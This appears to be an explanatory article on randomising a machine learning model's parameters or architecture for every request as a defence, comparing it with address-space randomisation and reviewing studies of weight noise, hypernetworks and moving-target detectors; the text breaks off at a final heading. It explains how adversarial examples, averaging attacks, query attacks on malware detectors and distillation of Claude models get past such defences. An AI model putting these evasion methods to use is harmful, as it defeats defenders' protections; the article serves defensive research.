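# Randomising a machine learning model afresh for every request as a security defence

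## The proposal and the attacks it is meant to hinder

A machine learning service normally uses the same trained model, with the same parameters, to answer every request until the operator installs an update. An attacker can therefore study the model for weeks and use the results whenever they like. Per-request randomisation is a proposed defence in which the system draws new parameters, a new architecture or both for each request (one input and its answer), using randomness from a physical process in the hardware, such as thermal noise. An attacker may know exactly how the operator makes the variants and still be unable to tell which one will answer next.

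Randomising a model for every request is a form of moving-target defence, in which a system keeps changing so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) describes the machine learning version as using several models instead of one and regularly changing the models or the way they produce predictions. The proposal combines per-request parameters, per-request architecture and hardware randomness. Researchers have tested these parts separately, but nobody seems to have published a system that combines them all.

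### A network small enough to write out

Take a neural network with two inputs, x1 and x2, say the brightness of two patches of a road sign. It has to choose between "stop" and "speed limit", and it does so with two intermediate units:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, 2·x2 − x1)

score = h1 − h2

A positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "speed limit". The *parameters*, or weights, are the six multipliers: 2 and −1 in each of the first two lines, and 1 and −1 in the last. Training finds them by adjusting them until the answers fit a collection of labelled examples. The *architecture* is the rest of the formula: the number of units (two), which numbers feed into which, and the rule that replaces negative sums with zero. *Inference* is working through the formula for one input. For (0.6, 0.5), it gives h1 = 0.7, h2 = 0.4 and a score of 0.3, so the answer is "stop".

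Real networks are mostly larger versions of this. The network for German traffic signs in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) has four layers of small filters that slide across the image, then two layers of 256 units, then 43 outputs, one for each kind of sign. All of that is the network's architecture, while its parameters are the numbers inside the filters and connections.

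Changing the input to (0.54, 0.56) lowers the score to −0.06 and flips the answer. An input altered slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer is called an *adversarial example*. Finding this one took no searching, because anyone who can read the six parameters can see that lowering x1 and raising x2 lowers the score. In a large network, the attacker gets the same information from the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each input number.

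### One request, from seed to disposal

The system begins by obtaining a *seed*, a short secret random value. The seed comes from hardware because a software pseudo-random generator is deterministic, so its whole output follows from its starting value. Bao, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Securing generative artificial intelligence with parallel magnetic tunnel junction true randomness*, built a source of random bits from tiny magnetic switches and fed the bits to an image generator. Insecure outputs fell by a factor of up to 18.6 compared with a low-quality random number generator, so the result does not show how much physical randomness improves on a good one.

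A pseudo-random generator then expands the seed into as many numbers as the variant needs. The patent *Defending neural networks by randomizing model weights* describes circuitry that does this and mixes the resulting values into the least significant digits of the weights.

The system uses the expanded numbers to compute the *draw*, the parameters and architecture for this request. In the toy network, the draw might slightly change the first four parameters. Variant A could have h1 = max(0, 2.2·x1 − 0.9·x2) and h2 = max(0, 1.9·x2 − 1.1·x1), and variant B could have h1 = max(0, 1.9·x1 − 1.1·x2) and h2 = max(0, 2.1·x2 − 0.9·x1). A draw that changed the architecture would instead add a third unit, skip a unit, or connect the units differently.

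The system runs the variant on the input, returns the answer and erases the variant. The next request starts from a new seed.

The nearest published system is *Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022), which generates new weights for every camera frame but keeps the network's design fixed and does not specify a hardware source for its random numbers. Other systems use physical noise directly as the source of randomness, without a seed. *Stochastic-HMDs* (2021) lowers the supply voltage of a malware detector so that its decisions vary, and *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) reports that the noise of an analogue chip makes attacks harder.

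### Accuracy when the answer depends on a draw

Write the randomised model as f(x; r), where x is the input and r the draw. An ordinary model is either right or wrong about a given input. A randomised one is right with some probability, so its accuracy is an average over inputs x with correct answers y:

accuracy = average over (x, y) of Pr[ f(x; r) = y ]

where Pr is the probability over draws. *Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs still answered correctly under a stated attack. If the attack may add any change τ up to a size α, then

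robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of the minimum, over all τ of size at most α, of Pr[ f(x + τ; r) = y ]

These are the complements of the risk and adversarial risk defined in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021). Testing a single attack can only overestimate the worst-case figure, because a better attack might find a more damaging τ.

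Suppose the system picks variants A and B equally often. Both answer "stop" for the original sign at (0.6, 0.5), so accuracy on that input is 1. If the attacker can change each number by up to 0.06, their strongest attack is (0.54, 0.56), which fools B but not A, so robust accuracy is one half. If they can change each number by up to 0.1, then (0.5, 0.6) fools both, and robust accuracy is zero.

In that formula, the attacker commits to τ before the system draws r. If the attacker could see r first, the minimum would move inside the probability, and robust accuracy would fall or stay where it was. The size of the fall measures how much keeping the draw secret helps the defence. In the toy network, secrecy doesn't help, because the same push (x1 down, x2 up) is the worst one for both variants. If A were weak only to one push and B only to the opposite one, an attacker who saw the draw would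 succeed every time, while one who had to guess would succeed half the time.

The defence therefore depends heavily on whether the variants have different weak spots. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) provides some evidence that they do. Networks with the same architecture and training process but different starting weights had different weak spots, and one attack found adversarial examples for them in different places. But an adversarial example built on one model can also mislead another, which is called *transfer*. Song and colleagues found in 2019 that examples built on one model still misled newly trained ones 7% to 17% of the time.

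Those models had each been trained separately. Adding a little noise to one trained model produces models that are much more alike, and the evidence conflicts on whether this helps. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) reports that adding small random noise to the weights significantly improved robustness and barely reduced accuracy (0.833 against 0.840 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs). *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) also tested weight noise on CIFAR-10, at several strengths, and found no significant gain.

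### Noise on the input, and choices made once

The notation f(x; r) also covers a different defence, in which the model stays fixed and the system adds random noise to the input. Pinot and colleagues study this form, written h(x + n), and report accuracy above 0.82 on CIFAR-10 with a guaranteed robust accuracy of 0.45 against changes of a stated size. The two kinds of randomness pose much the same problem for an attacker who only wants a wrong answer, but they differ for one who wants the parameters, because input noise leaves those unchanged in memory. Much of the published evidence on randomised defences concerns input noise, so it cannot be assumed to apply to randomised models. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), for example, examines three defences, all of which use input noise.

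How often the system randomises also matters. In the 2019 design of Song and colleagues, a car retrains its own models while its computer is idle and then uses them until the next replacement. Each car ends up with different models, so a model stolen from one is of limited use against the others, but a car's models do not change from one request to the next. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) falls between that design and per-request randomisation, replacing its pool of models after a set number of queries.

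Drawing afresh for every request may be the strongest version against an attacker who needs to learn the current model, but it lets an attacker retry an input that failed. Lucas and colleagues compare f(x; r), with r new each time, to f(x; d), with d chosen at random once at deployment and then kept. For a single attempt, the two are equally accurate on average. If an adversarial example fails against a fixed d, it will always fail, but under fresh draws the attacker can send it again and may succeed. The input (0.54, 0.56) fools the toy system half the time, so two attempts succeed at least once with probability three quarters. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign gets repeated attempts with no extra effort, because a car's camera photographs the sign frame after frame.

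### Who attacks, and what each has to know

**The fully informed maker of adversarial examples.** NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses *white-box* for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. For a randomised model, it is sensible to read this in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, the security design rule that the enemy knows the whole system except the key. The attacker then has the base model, the recipe for variants and the odds of each, and lacks only the random value r. They can still use the averaging attack, which optimises an example against the average of many draws. White-box work has produced black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign and printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition.

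An attacker who cannot see inside the target can train a substitute model, build adversarial examples on it and rely on them transferring to the target. To train the substitute, they need either suitable data or a supply of the target's answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces the method for deeper image classifiers to 2017 work by Papernot and others, who trained the substitute on outputs from the target's public interface. This attacker does not need to know which variant will answer, so a fresh draw hinders them only to the extent that the variants' weaknesses differ from the substitute's.

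A *black-box* attacker sees only what the model returns. They can change an input slightly, see how the confidence score moves and continue in the direction that helps. If the service returns only labels, they can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Random draws make successive answers harder to compare, because a difference may come from the draw rather than the input. Some attackers use less methodical techniques. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, most of which were made by cropping, masking or blurring images. These techniques do not depend on a particular variant of the model, so keeping the draw secret seems unlikely to hinder the people who use them.

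**Model copying.** *JudgeStealer* (2026) separates copying a model's behaviour from recovering its internal components, such as its weights. Behaviour is the more commercially valuable target. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names three laboratories that, by the company's account, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to train their own models on the answers. In September 2026, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that US agencies attributed such campaigns to six China-based firms. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from the company's own early evidence, that its new methods reduce harvested data by around 90 to 99%. Randomising the model seems a weak defence against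 copying behaviour, because every variant must still give good answers, and those are what the copier wants. It makes reconstructing exact weights from the answers harder, since the weights change from one answer to the next.

**An attacker who reads or corrupts the machine's memory** targets the computer that runs the model. They may infer the weights by comparing recordings of a *side channel*, a physical trace of the computation such as its power consumption, over many runs. *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI* (2025) attributes this exposure to the usual practice of using the same trained weights for every inference. The attacker may also flip stored bits. If this changes the first parameter in the toy network from 2 to −2, the unaltered road sign at (0.6, 0.5) scores −0.4 and the network classifies it as "speed limit". Drawing a new variant for each request disrupts the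 comparison of recordings and overwrites a bit flipped in the previous variant, but it does not repair damage to the stored base model or generator from which the system computes every later variant.

Defences against this last attacker often use *output-preserving randomisation*, a random change to how the machine stores or executes the model that leaves its answers the same. Computing h2 before h1, for example, does not change the score, but someone recording power consumption no longer knows which unit they are observing. This does not protect against adversarial examples, because an input that fools the network in one order also fools it in the other.

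## What frequent change adds to a secret

Hiding a random setting from an attacker and changing it often are separate measures. Software engineers tried both on ordinary programs before anyone applied them to machine learning models, and the results give a fair idea of what choosing a new setting for every request can add to secrecy.

### From hidden addresses to Morpheus

Many attacks on software exploit a buffer overflow, a bug that lets an overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. The attacker uses the spill to make the program jump to code of their choosing, which requires knowing the code's address. *Address space layout randomisation* (ASLR) hides the address by having the operating system shift each large block of a program's memory by a random amount when the program starts. An attack that uses a fixed address will then usually jump to the wrong place and crash the program. *Effectiveness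 of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight) dates the first implementation to 2000, in a Linux project called PaX. Windows, Linux and Mac OS X all had some form of ASLR by the end of that decade.

ASLR normally chooses the shifts once, at the start, and a server program may then run for a long time. Moving-target defences try to deny the attacker that time by randomising again while the program runs. One candidate is *instruction set randomisation*, which scrambles a program's machine code with a secret key and unscrambles it during execution, so that code injected by someone without the key becomes gibberish. Evans and colleagues report changing such keys every 100 milliseconds, with an average loss of 14% in speed. The Morpheus processor, a University of Michigan design, uses hardware to disguise the addresses and code that an attacker would need, and changes the disguise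 about every 50 milliseconds.

### Pure guessing

Suppose a system has 1,024 equally likely settings, an attack works against only one of them, and a failed guess tells the attacker only that the guess was wrong. If the setting is fixed, the attacker can cross off each failure. The right guess is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so the average number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + 1,024) / 1,024 = 1,025 / 2 = 512.5

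If the system draws a new setting after every guess, crossing off failed guesses doesn't help the attacker, because the setting just ruled out may be the next one drawn. Each guess succeeds with probability p = 1/1,024. The average number of guesses E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, since the attacker always makes one guess and must start over if it fails. This gives E = 1/p = 1,024.

So re-drawing the setting for every request, the most frequent change possible, only doubles the attacker's work. One more random bit would do the same for a setting that never changes, by doubling the number of possible settings to 2,048. Re-drawing does remove the attacker's guarantee of success. An attacker needs at most 1,024 guesses to find a fixed setting, but has a 37% chance of still failing after that many against a re-drawn one.

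Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, derived the factor of two for ASLR and showed how little it can help in practice. They attacked an Apache web server on which PaX hid the position of a shared code library among 65,536 possibilities (16 bits). Each probe made the server jump to a guessed address for the library's "sleep" function. After a wrong guess, the process handling the connection crashed and Apache replaced it with another that had the same memory layout. After a right guess, the connection hung for 16 seconds, which revealed the position of everything else in the library.

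The attack took an average of 216 seconds over ten trials, and the slowest trial took 810. Changing the server's layout after every crash would have raised the expected number of probes from 32,768 to 65,536, or from under four minutes to about seven at the same pace. Shacham and colleagues thought that moving to 64-bit machines was more promising, because at least 40 bits would be available for randomisation.

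### Learning first and exploiting later

Re-drawing the setting helps much more when the attacker can learn it piece by piece. Evans and colleagues model an attack on a key of four bytes, each with 256 possible values. Guessing the whole key at once means choosing from about 4.3 billion possibilities. But if the attacker can confirm each byte before moving on to the next, they need at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, and 514 on average.

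Now let the system change the key after every m probes, so that the attacker has to find all four bytes within one such period or start again. Each byte takes between 1 and 256 probes, with every number equally likely. Counting the combinations that add up to m or less gives the chance of success in one period (for m up to 256):

P(m) = m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3) / (24 × 256⁴)

The table applies this formula to the rates of change that Evans and colleagues consider. The last column assumes 150 probes a second, roughly the speed of the attack on Apache.

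| New key | Chance of success within 1,024 probes | Time until success is 90% likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Certain | 5 seconds |
| Every 100 probes | 1 in 110 | 28 minutes |
| Every 50 probes | 1 in 930 | 4 hours |
| Every 25 probes | 1 in 8,300 | 36 hours |
| Every 4 probes | 1 in 17 million | 8 years |

Evans and colleagues call the defence ineffective when the key changes every 50 or 100 probes, which seems fair if nothing stops the attacker from continuing for a few hours. If the key changes every four probes, the attacker has to get all four bytes right the first time, which is no easier than guessing the whole key. Frequent change stops the attacker from learning the key one byte at a time, but it doesn't make the key any more secret.

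Some bugs leak the whole setting in a single reply. Evans and colleagues estimate that an automated attacker can then send the exploit after about two network round trips, so the system has to change between requests. They considered this too resource-intensive for most services. Per-request randomisation of a model, however, would change the weights this often, so any weights an attacker extracts during one request would be out of date by the next.

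### What does not expire

An attacker who has recovered a hundred old draws knows a good deal about the distribution they came from, even though none of them is likely to come up again. That knowledge stays useful as long as the operator makes variants the same way.

In ordinary software, the simplest way to use it is to build an attack that works on many settings at once. Attackers have long padded their malicious code with a run of do-nothing instructions, so that a jump landing anywhere in the run slides forward into the code. According to Evans and colleagues, a run of 127 such instructions makes about 128 positions work instead of one. Against 1,024 equally likely positions, each attempt would then succeed one time in eight. In general, if W is the set of settings on which an attack works and r is the current draw, then

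chance of success per attempt = Pr[ r is in W ]

This formula does not include the rate of change. Frequent change also does not help against an attack that does not depend on the randomised part. For example, an attack that enters database commands into a web form works whatever the memory layout.

Attacks that work on many settings are much easier to find for machine learning models than for randomised memory addresses, because adversarial examples transfer between similar models, whereas a jump to nearly the right address usually just crashes the program. In the toy network, switching between variants A and B a thousand times a second would not stop an input that fools both. Likewise, there is no reason to expect more frequent retraining to reduce the transfer that Song and colleagues measured between an original model and newly trained ones, as long as every new model comes from the same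 process.

### Idle time, query counts and single requests

Published designs for machine learning differ in what triggers a change. Song and colleagues' 2019 design, called *fMTD*, uses a computer's idle time to make several copies of the factory model, add random changes to each copy's parameters and retrain the copies. This retraining can be up to four times faster than training from scratch. The copies vote on each input, and strong disagreement among them warns of an attack. This trigger fails on a computer that is never idle, because its models never change.

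Morphence, the predecessor of *Morphence-2.0*, counts queries instead. It replaces its pool of ten models after every 1,000 queries. For each input it returns the answer of the most confident model, so the same input gets the same answer until the pool expires. Ideally each pool would serve as few queries as possible, but the system must not run out of finished pools while it trains the next one. If training a pool took an hour and the system answered ten queries a second, each pool would have to last 36,000 queries on average, unless the operator trained several pools at once. Retraining is therefore far too slow to change the model at every request. Sardino instead generates new weights for every camera frame.

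*StratDef* can change at every request because it trains its models in advance. It keeps a fixed set of models of different kinds, such as neural networks and decision trees, and picks one each time according to a calculated strategy. An earlier design of this type chose among three to six known models, and Song and colleagues had already objected that an attacker might find one example that fools them all.

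### Tests on malware detectors

Rashid and Such tested these ideas in 2023 on detectors that classify programs as malicious or harmless. They attacked Morphence, StratDef, DeepMTD (a later version of fMTD by the same researchers) and MTDeep, which uses game theory to set how often it uses each of its models. They used two collections of Android programs, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and one of Windows programs, SLEIPNIR. Each detector's input was a long list of features, each marked present or absent in the program. The attackers had to change the features of about 230 malicious programs per collection without changing what the programs did. The attackers saw only the detector's verdicts and did not know that it was a moving target.

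The transfer attack used four different substitute models trained on the detector's verdicts, and kept only the disguised programs that fooled at least three of them. The query attack copied features from harmless programs into a malicious one, checking the verdict along the way, until the detector accepted it. The table shows how often the disguised programs got past the detector.

| Collection | Transfer attack, average | Transfer attack, highest | Query attack, average | Query attack, highest |
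| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DREBIN | 56% | 96.3% | 72% | 99% |
| SLEIPNIR | 12.9% | 42.3% | 69% | 91% |
| AndroZoo | 50.3% | 96.1% | 90.3% | 100% |

The transfer averages include simpler versions of the attack from earlier research, and the rates count only programs that had already fooled the substitutes. The query averages include some ordinary static defences that Rashid and Such tested for comparison. Even so, these are poor results for the defenders, especially as the query attack got past most defences with an average of fewer than 100 queries on the Android collections and fewer than 150 on the Windows one.

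Two of the four defences did badly throughout, but they hardly changed, so their failures provide little evidence about the effect of frequent change. DeepMTD makes new models only when it has been idle for a while, and its answers in the tests were almost constant. MTDeep's optimiser selected a single model.

The other two did better, though unevenly. The transfer attack got past Morphence only about 1% of the time on Windows programs, but Morphence raised more false alarms. StratDef let through fewer than 1% of transfer attacks on AndroZoo, but the query attack got past it on the same collection. StratDef is Rashid and Such's own design, so it would help if someone else repeated the comparison.

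They also submitted each successful example 100 times. Against DeepMTD, Morphence and MTDeep, every submission succeeded. Against StratDef, examples from the transfer attack succeeded on average 95% of the time on DREBIN, 65% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR. Choosing a model afresh for each request made the attack much less reliable on AndroZoo and SLEIPNIR but barely affected it on DREBIN, presumably because StratDef's models for DREBIN shared most of their weaknesses.

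Morphence's trigger for replacing its pool, a query budget, is itself a weakness. Rashid and Such sent Morphence the same input up to 10,000 times. The answer changed somewhere between 3,000 and 5,000 queries and again between 7,000 and 8,000, from which they inferred a budget of 1,000 queries or fewer. An attacker who knows the budget can finish an attack before it runs out, and might also use it up on purpose to start on a fresh pool. Rashid and Such suggest the first tactic but did not test it separately. It looks easy, because their query attack usually needed far fewer than 1,000 queries.

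They recommend that change should depend on time or chance, and never on users' activity alone. Evans and colleagues gave a similar warning about programs that re-randomise after a crash, because an attacker may find a way to probe without causing one. Re-drawing the model for every request also depends on users' activity, but the model never stays the same between requests, so an attacker has no query budget to discover.

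### Does security grow in proportion to entropy?

Janani (2025), in *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection*, attributes to Zhuang and colleagues the hypothesis that a moving-target defence is effective in direct proportion to the entropy of its configuration. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If setting i has probability pᵢ, then

H = − Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For 1,024 equally likely settings, H is 10 bits.

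Taken literally, the hypothesis fails even for pure guessing. Going from 10 bits to 20 raises the average number of guesses against a re-drawn setting from 1,024 to 1,048,576, whereas proportionality would only double it. Janani also states that each extra bit doubles the number of attempts, which is exponential growth. Measuring effectiveness on a logarithmic scale makes the hypothesis hold, but only if all settings are equally likely and an attack works on just one of them.

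Suppose instead that the system picks one setting half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 262,144 others. Its entropy is again exactly 10 bits, but an attacker who always guesses the most common setting is right half the time. A better measure for a defender is the *min-entropy*, −log₂ of the probability of the most likely setting, which is 1 bit here.

Even min-entropy is too generous when one attack works on several settings. What counts then is the best single attack available:

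effective bits = − log₂ ( highest value of Pr[ r is in W ] over all attacks )

In the toy network, a random choice between A and B has one bit of entropy. The defence gets the full benefit of that bit against small changes to the input, where the best attack fools only one variant, but no benefit against larger changes, where one attack fools both. DeepMTD, a real defence, had the same problem. The random changes to its many weights had very high entropy and nobody could guess them, but the attacks still succeeded.

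The same reasoning applies to combining two kinds of randomness. With 1,024 possible sets of parameters and 1,024 architectures, an attacker who had to guess both at once would face about a million combinations, but would need at most 2,048 guesses if the draw stayed fixed and each could be tested separately. Evans and colleagues make this point about combining ASLR with instruction set randomisation, where the numbers of possibilities multiply only if the attacker has to break both together.

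*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) gives an example in which combining two sources of change did help. The attacker feeds false sensor readings to a power grid. The readings have to be consistent with the grid's electrical properties and also fool a neural network trained to spot false data. In simulations, a changing pool of networks detected up to 94.2% of these attacks. When the operator also varied the electrical properties of some transmission lines, detection rose above 99%. Varying the lines alone could also expose the attacks, but only with large and costly changes. Adding the line changes helped because they also invalidated what the attacker knew about how the grid would behave.

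## Drawing new parameters for each request

Retraining a model for every request is too slow. A system can instead give each request its own parameters by adding random noise to the weights of a trained model or, like Sardino, by running a second network that outputs complete sets of weights. Adding noise is much simpler.

### Adding noise to trained weights

For each trained weight wᵢ, the system draws a small random number eᵢ and uses

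w̃ᵢ = wᵢ + eᵢ

The noise usually follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation s that sets its typical size.

Small noise barely affects accuracy because the errors partly cancel. A unit that should compute w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … is off by e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + …, where some terms are positive and others negative. The standard deviation of the total error is

s · √(x₁² + x₂² + …)

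With a hundred inputs all equal to 1, the typical error is therefore 10s rather than 100s. In the toy network, noise with s = 0.01 on all six weights changes the score of the original sign at (0.6, 0.5) by about 0.014. That score is 0.3, so the noise almost never changes the answer.

By the same arithmetic, the noise is much more likely to undo an adversarial example that lies close to the boundary. An attacker who stops just past the boundary, at (0.549, 0.551), gets a score of −0.006, and the noise restores the right answer about a third of the time. If the attacker goes on to (0.54, 0.56), the score is −0.06 and the noise restores it less than once in 200,000 draws.

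Real networks behave in much the same way. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which left accuracy on unaltered inputs at 99.3% for handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and lowered it from 96.3% to 96.2% for German traffic signs. The attacks were built on the noise-free model, with a "confidence" setting that fixed the margin by which the wrong answer had to beat the others. At a setting of 0, the attack stops just past the boundary. The table gives the noisy model's accuracy on the resulting images, almost all of which the noise-free model got wrong.

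| Images and attacker's aim | Confidence 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, a chosen wrong answer | 69.7% | 8.9% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| MNIST, a chosen wrong answer | 66.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, a chosen wrong answer | 41.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong answer | 68.6% | 63.9% | 48.1% | 27.4% |
| MNIST, any wrong answer | 74.2% | 58.1% | 45.6% | 27.9% |
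| Traffic signs, any wrong answer | 64.2% | 55.7% | 48.2% | 30.5% |

The paper's headline improvement of 74.2% is the best entry in the table. An attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer on MNIST could cut the defended model's accuracy from 66.3% to zero by raising the confidence from 0 to 5, with changes only 20% larger on average.

Picking at random from ten separately trained models, one of which the attacker knew, gave 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.9% for the noisy model in the same case. One would expect this gap if noisy copies share most of their weak spots and separately trained models share fewer.

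The paper also tried majority votes among noisy copies, but some of those figures are hard to believe. Against CIFAR-10 attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong answer with a confidence of 10, a single noisy copy was right 0.2% of the time and a vote of 20 copies was right 55% of the time. Copies that are almost always wrong can't produce a vote that is usually right, so the vote presumably used different noise from the single-copy test.

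Other attacks limited how much each pixel could change. With a limit of 0.03, about 3% of the brightness range, the noisy model kept 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker wanted any wrong answer. The attack was weak, though, since the noise-free model still kept 38%.

More noise might undo stronger attacks, but it also lowers accuracy, which limits how much can be added. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that noise of 0.02, added only when the network was in use, reduced one network to random guessing. Training with noise restored its accuracy. The same amount of noise evidently affects some networks much more than others, so an operator cannot simply copy a value that worked for another network.

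### Randomising the last digits

The circuit in *Defending neural networks by randomizing model weights*, a US patent granted in January 2023, replaces the last digits of each weight with random ones:

w̃ = trunc(w, l) + Y

where l is the number of digits to remove and Y is the random replacement. In the patent's example, a weight of 1.2372 loses its last two digits and becomes 1.2312 in one copy of the network, 1.2345 in another and 1.2329 in a third. The random digits exist only inside the multiplying circuits, so someone who reads the stored weights from memory does not get them. The circuit can draw new digits each time it loads the network, after a set number of loads or at random intervals. It would therefore have to reload the network for every request to achieve per-request randomisation.

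According to the patent, this greatly improves robustness with little loss of accuracy, and keeping the seed and the noise distribution secret makes the averaging attack harder. The toy network gives a reason to doubt this. Replacing two digits in each of its six weights (treating 2 as 2.0000, and so on) produces 100⁶ variants, or a trillion, and all of them misclassify the altered sign at (0.54, 0.56). An attacker who has the leading digits knows each weight to within 0.01, which is enough to build an adversarial example.

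The patent suggests choosing the amount of noise by increasing it until accuracy on harmless data falls below a threshold, and several of its claims require at least 90% correct answers. This procedure finds the most noise the network can tolerate, but it doesn't test whether that much noise stops an attack.

### Letting training choose the noise

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, made the amount of noise something that the network learns. Each layer has its own noise coefficient α, and the system uses

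w̃ᵢ = wᵢ + α · ηᵢ

where ηᵢ is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the weights in that layer. A coefficient of 0.1 thus means noise a tenth as large as the spread of the weights, which avoids having to pick an absolute size. Since the rate of change of w̃ᵢ with α is just ηᵢ, training can adjust α by the same gradient method that it uses for the weights.

Ordinary training almost eliminates the noise, because noise makes the training examples harder to fit. In a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, every noise coefficient shrank to less than 0.01. The network was 92.1% accurate on unaltered images and 0% accurate under an attack that took seven gradient steps and could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The noise-free model kept 38% accuracy in the 2018 test under almost the same limit, which confirms how weak that test was.

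Rakin and colleagues therefore combined the noise with *adversarial training*, in which the network also learns from adversarial examples built against it during training. The training problem becomes

minimum over w and α of [ maximum over x′ of loss(x′; w, α) ]

where x′ is any permitted alteration of the input. In practice half the weight in the loss went to unaltered images. Noise now has some use, because it interferes with the attack. The coefficients settled between 0.05 and 0.77 in the first five layers and stayed at 0.033 or less in the other fifteen, so successive draws differed mainly in the early layers.

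The noisy network reached 45.9% robust accuracy, against 39.1% for adversarial training alone, and was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images (84.9% against 83.8%). Turning the noise off after training lowered its robust accuracy to 31.5%. The noise might have helped only by disrupting the attack, because each step used the gradient from a different draw. Rakin and colleagues rejected that explanation because the network passed five standard checks for misleading gradients and remained ahead when they increased the attack to 100 steps. However, a different attack, which searched for the smallest successful change to each image, needed changes of the same average size (1.97) against a wider version of the network with or without the noise.

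In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested the explanation directly with an attack that averaged over 25 draws at each step. They used a 50-layer network and photographs from 100 categories of ImageNet, a larger collection.

| Largest change to a pixel | Adversarial training alone | With noise, ordinary attack | With noise, averaging attack |
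| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise seemed to help until the attack took it into account, and then the network did worse than it would have without noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same in all 16 of their comparisons using the ten-step averaging attack, including six on a transformer, a different type of network. Part of the deficit may come from a trade-off with ordinary accuracy, which was higher for the noisy 50-layer networks. Even so, learned weight noise seems to offer little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

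More recent work has not settled on randomising weights while the model is in use. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) mentions a method that uses prediction bias and gradient similarity to set lower and upper bounds on random weights. Presumably the lower bound makes the variants' gradients differ enough to hinder an attacker, and the upper bound protects accuracy. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) concerns random changes to a model's output scores instead. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) uses random errors from a graphics processor running at reduced voltage, but only during training, so the finished model always gives the same answer to the same input. This avoids the problem of noise that merely confuses the attack, but it also gives up any benefit from drawing parameters the attacker doesn't know.

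### Generating whole sets of weights

Song and colleagues built Sardino around a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output is the weights of another network. The network that reads the traffic signs has two layers of 32 small filters and a final layer with one output for each kind of sign. The hypernetwork produces its weights as follows:

1. The system draws 256 random numbers from a Gaussian distribution.
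2. An encoder, a small network with two layers of 64 units, turns them into three codes of 64 numbers, one code for each layer of the sign reader.
3. Three more small networks each turn one code into all the weights of one layer.

The encoder's first layer has only 64 units, so every generated weight depends on 64 numbers. Those numbers still have far too many possible combinations of values for an attacker to guess. Whether the variants have different weak spots depends on how the hypernetwork was trained.

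Its training uses three measures of loss. The first is the usual one for classification, J₁, which is low when the generated networks give high probability to the correct answer. The second rewards diversity:

J₂ = exp(−V)

where V is the variance of each generated weight across a batch of draws, averaged over all the weights. J₂ is 1 if every draw is identical and approaches 0 as the draws spread out. The exponential prevents training from lowering the total loss indefinitely by making the weights ever more varied.

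The third loss belongs to an opponent, a separate attack network that turns random numbers into an alteration δ of the image. Training adjusts the attack network to minimise

J₃ = F_y(x + δ) − max F_i(x + δ) + ‖δ‖

Here F_y is the score of the correct answer, the maximum is taken over the scores of all wrong answers, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration. Lowering J₃ means giving a wrong answer the highest score while changing the image as little as possible. The hypernetwork trains at the same time to minimise J₁ + J₂. Song and colleagues chose a learned opponent rather than a standard attack because training against one attack tends to protect mainly against that attack.

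J₂'s weakness is that it rewards differences in weights, and networks with different weights can still make the same mistakes. In the toy network, changing h1 to max(0, 20·x1 − 10·x2) and multiplying it by 0.1 in the last line leaves every answer the same. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines a defence that deliberately changes weights in such ways to hinder thieves, and finds that an attacker can undo it. Song and colleagues confirmed that J₂ increased the variance of the weights, but that alone does not show that the networks' weak spots became more varied.

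### From a camera frame to an answer

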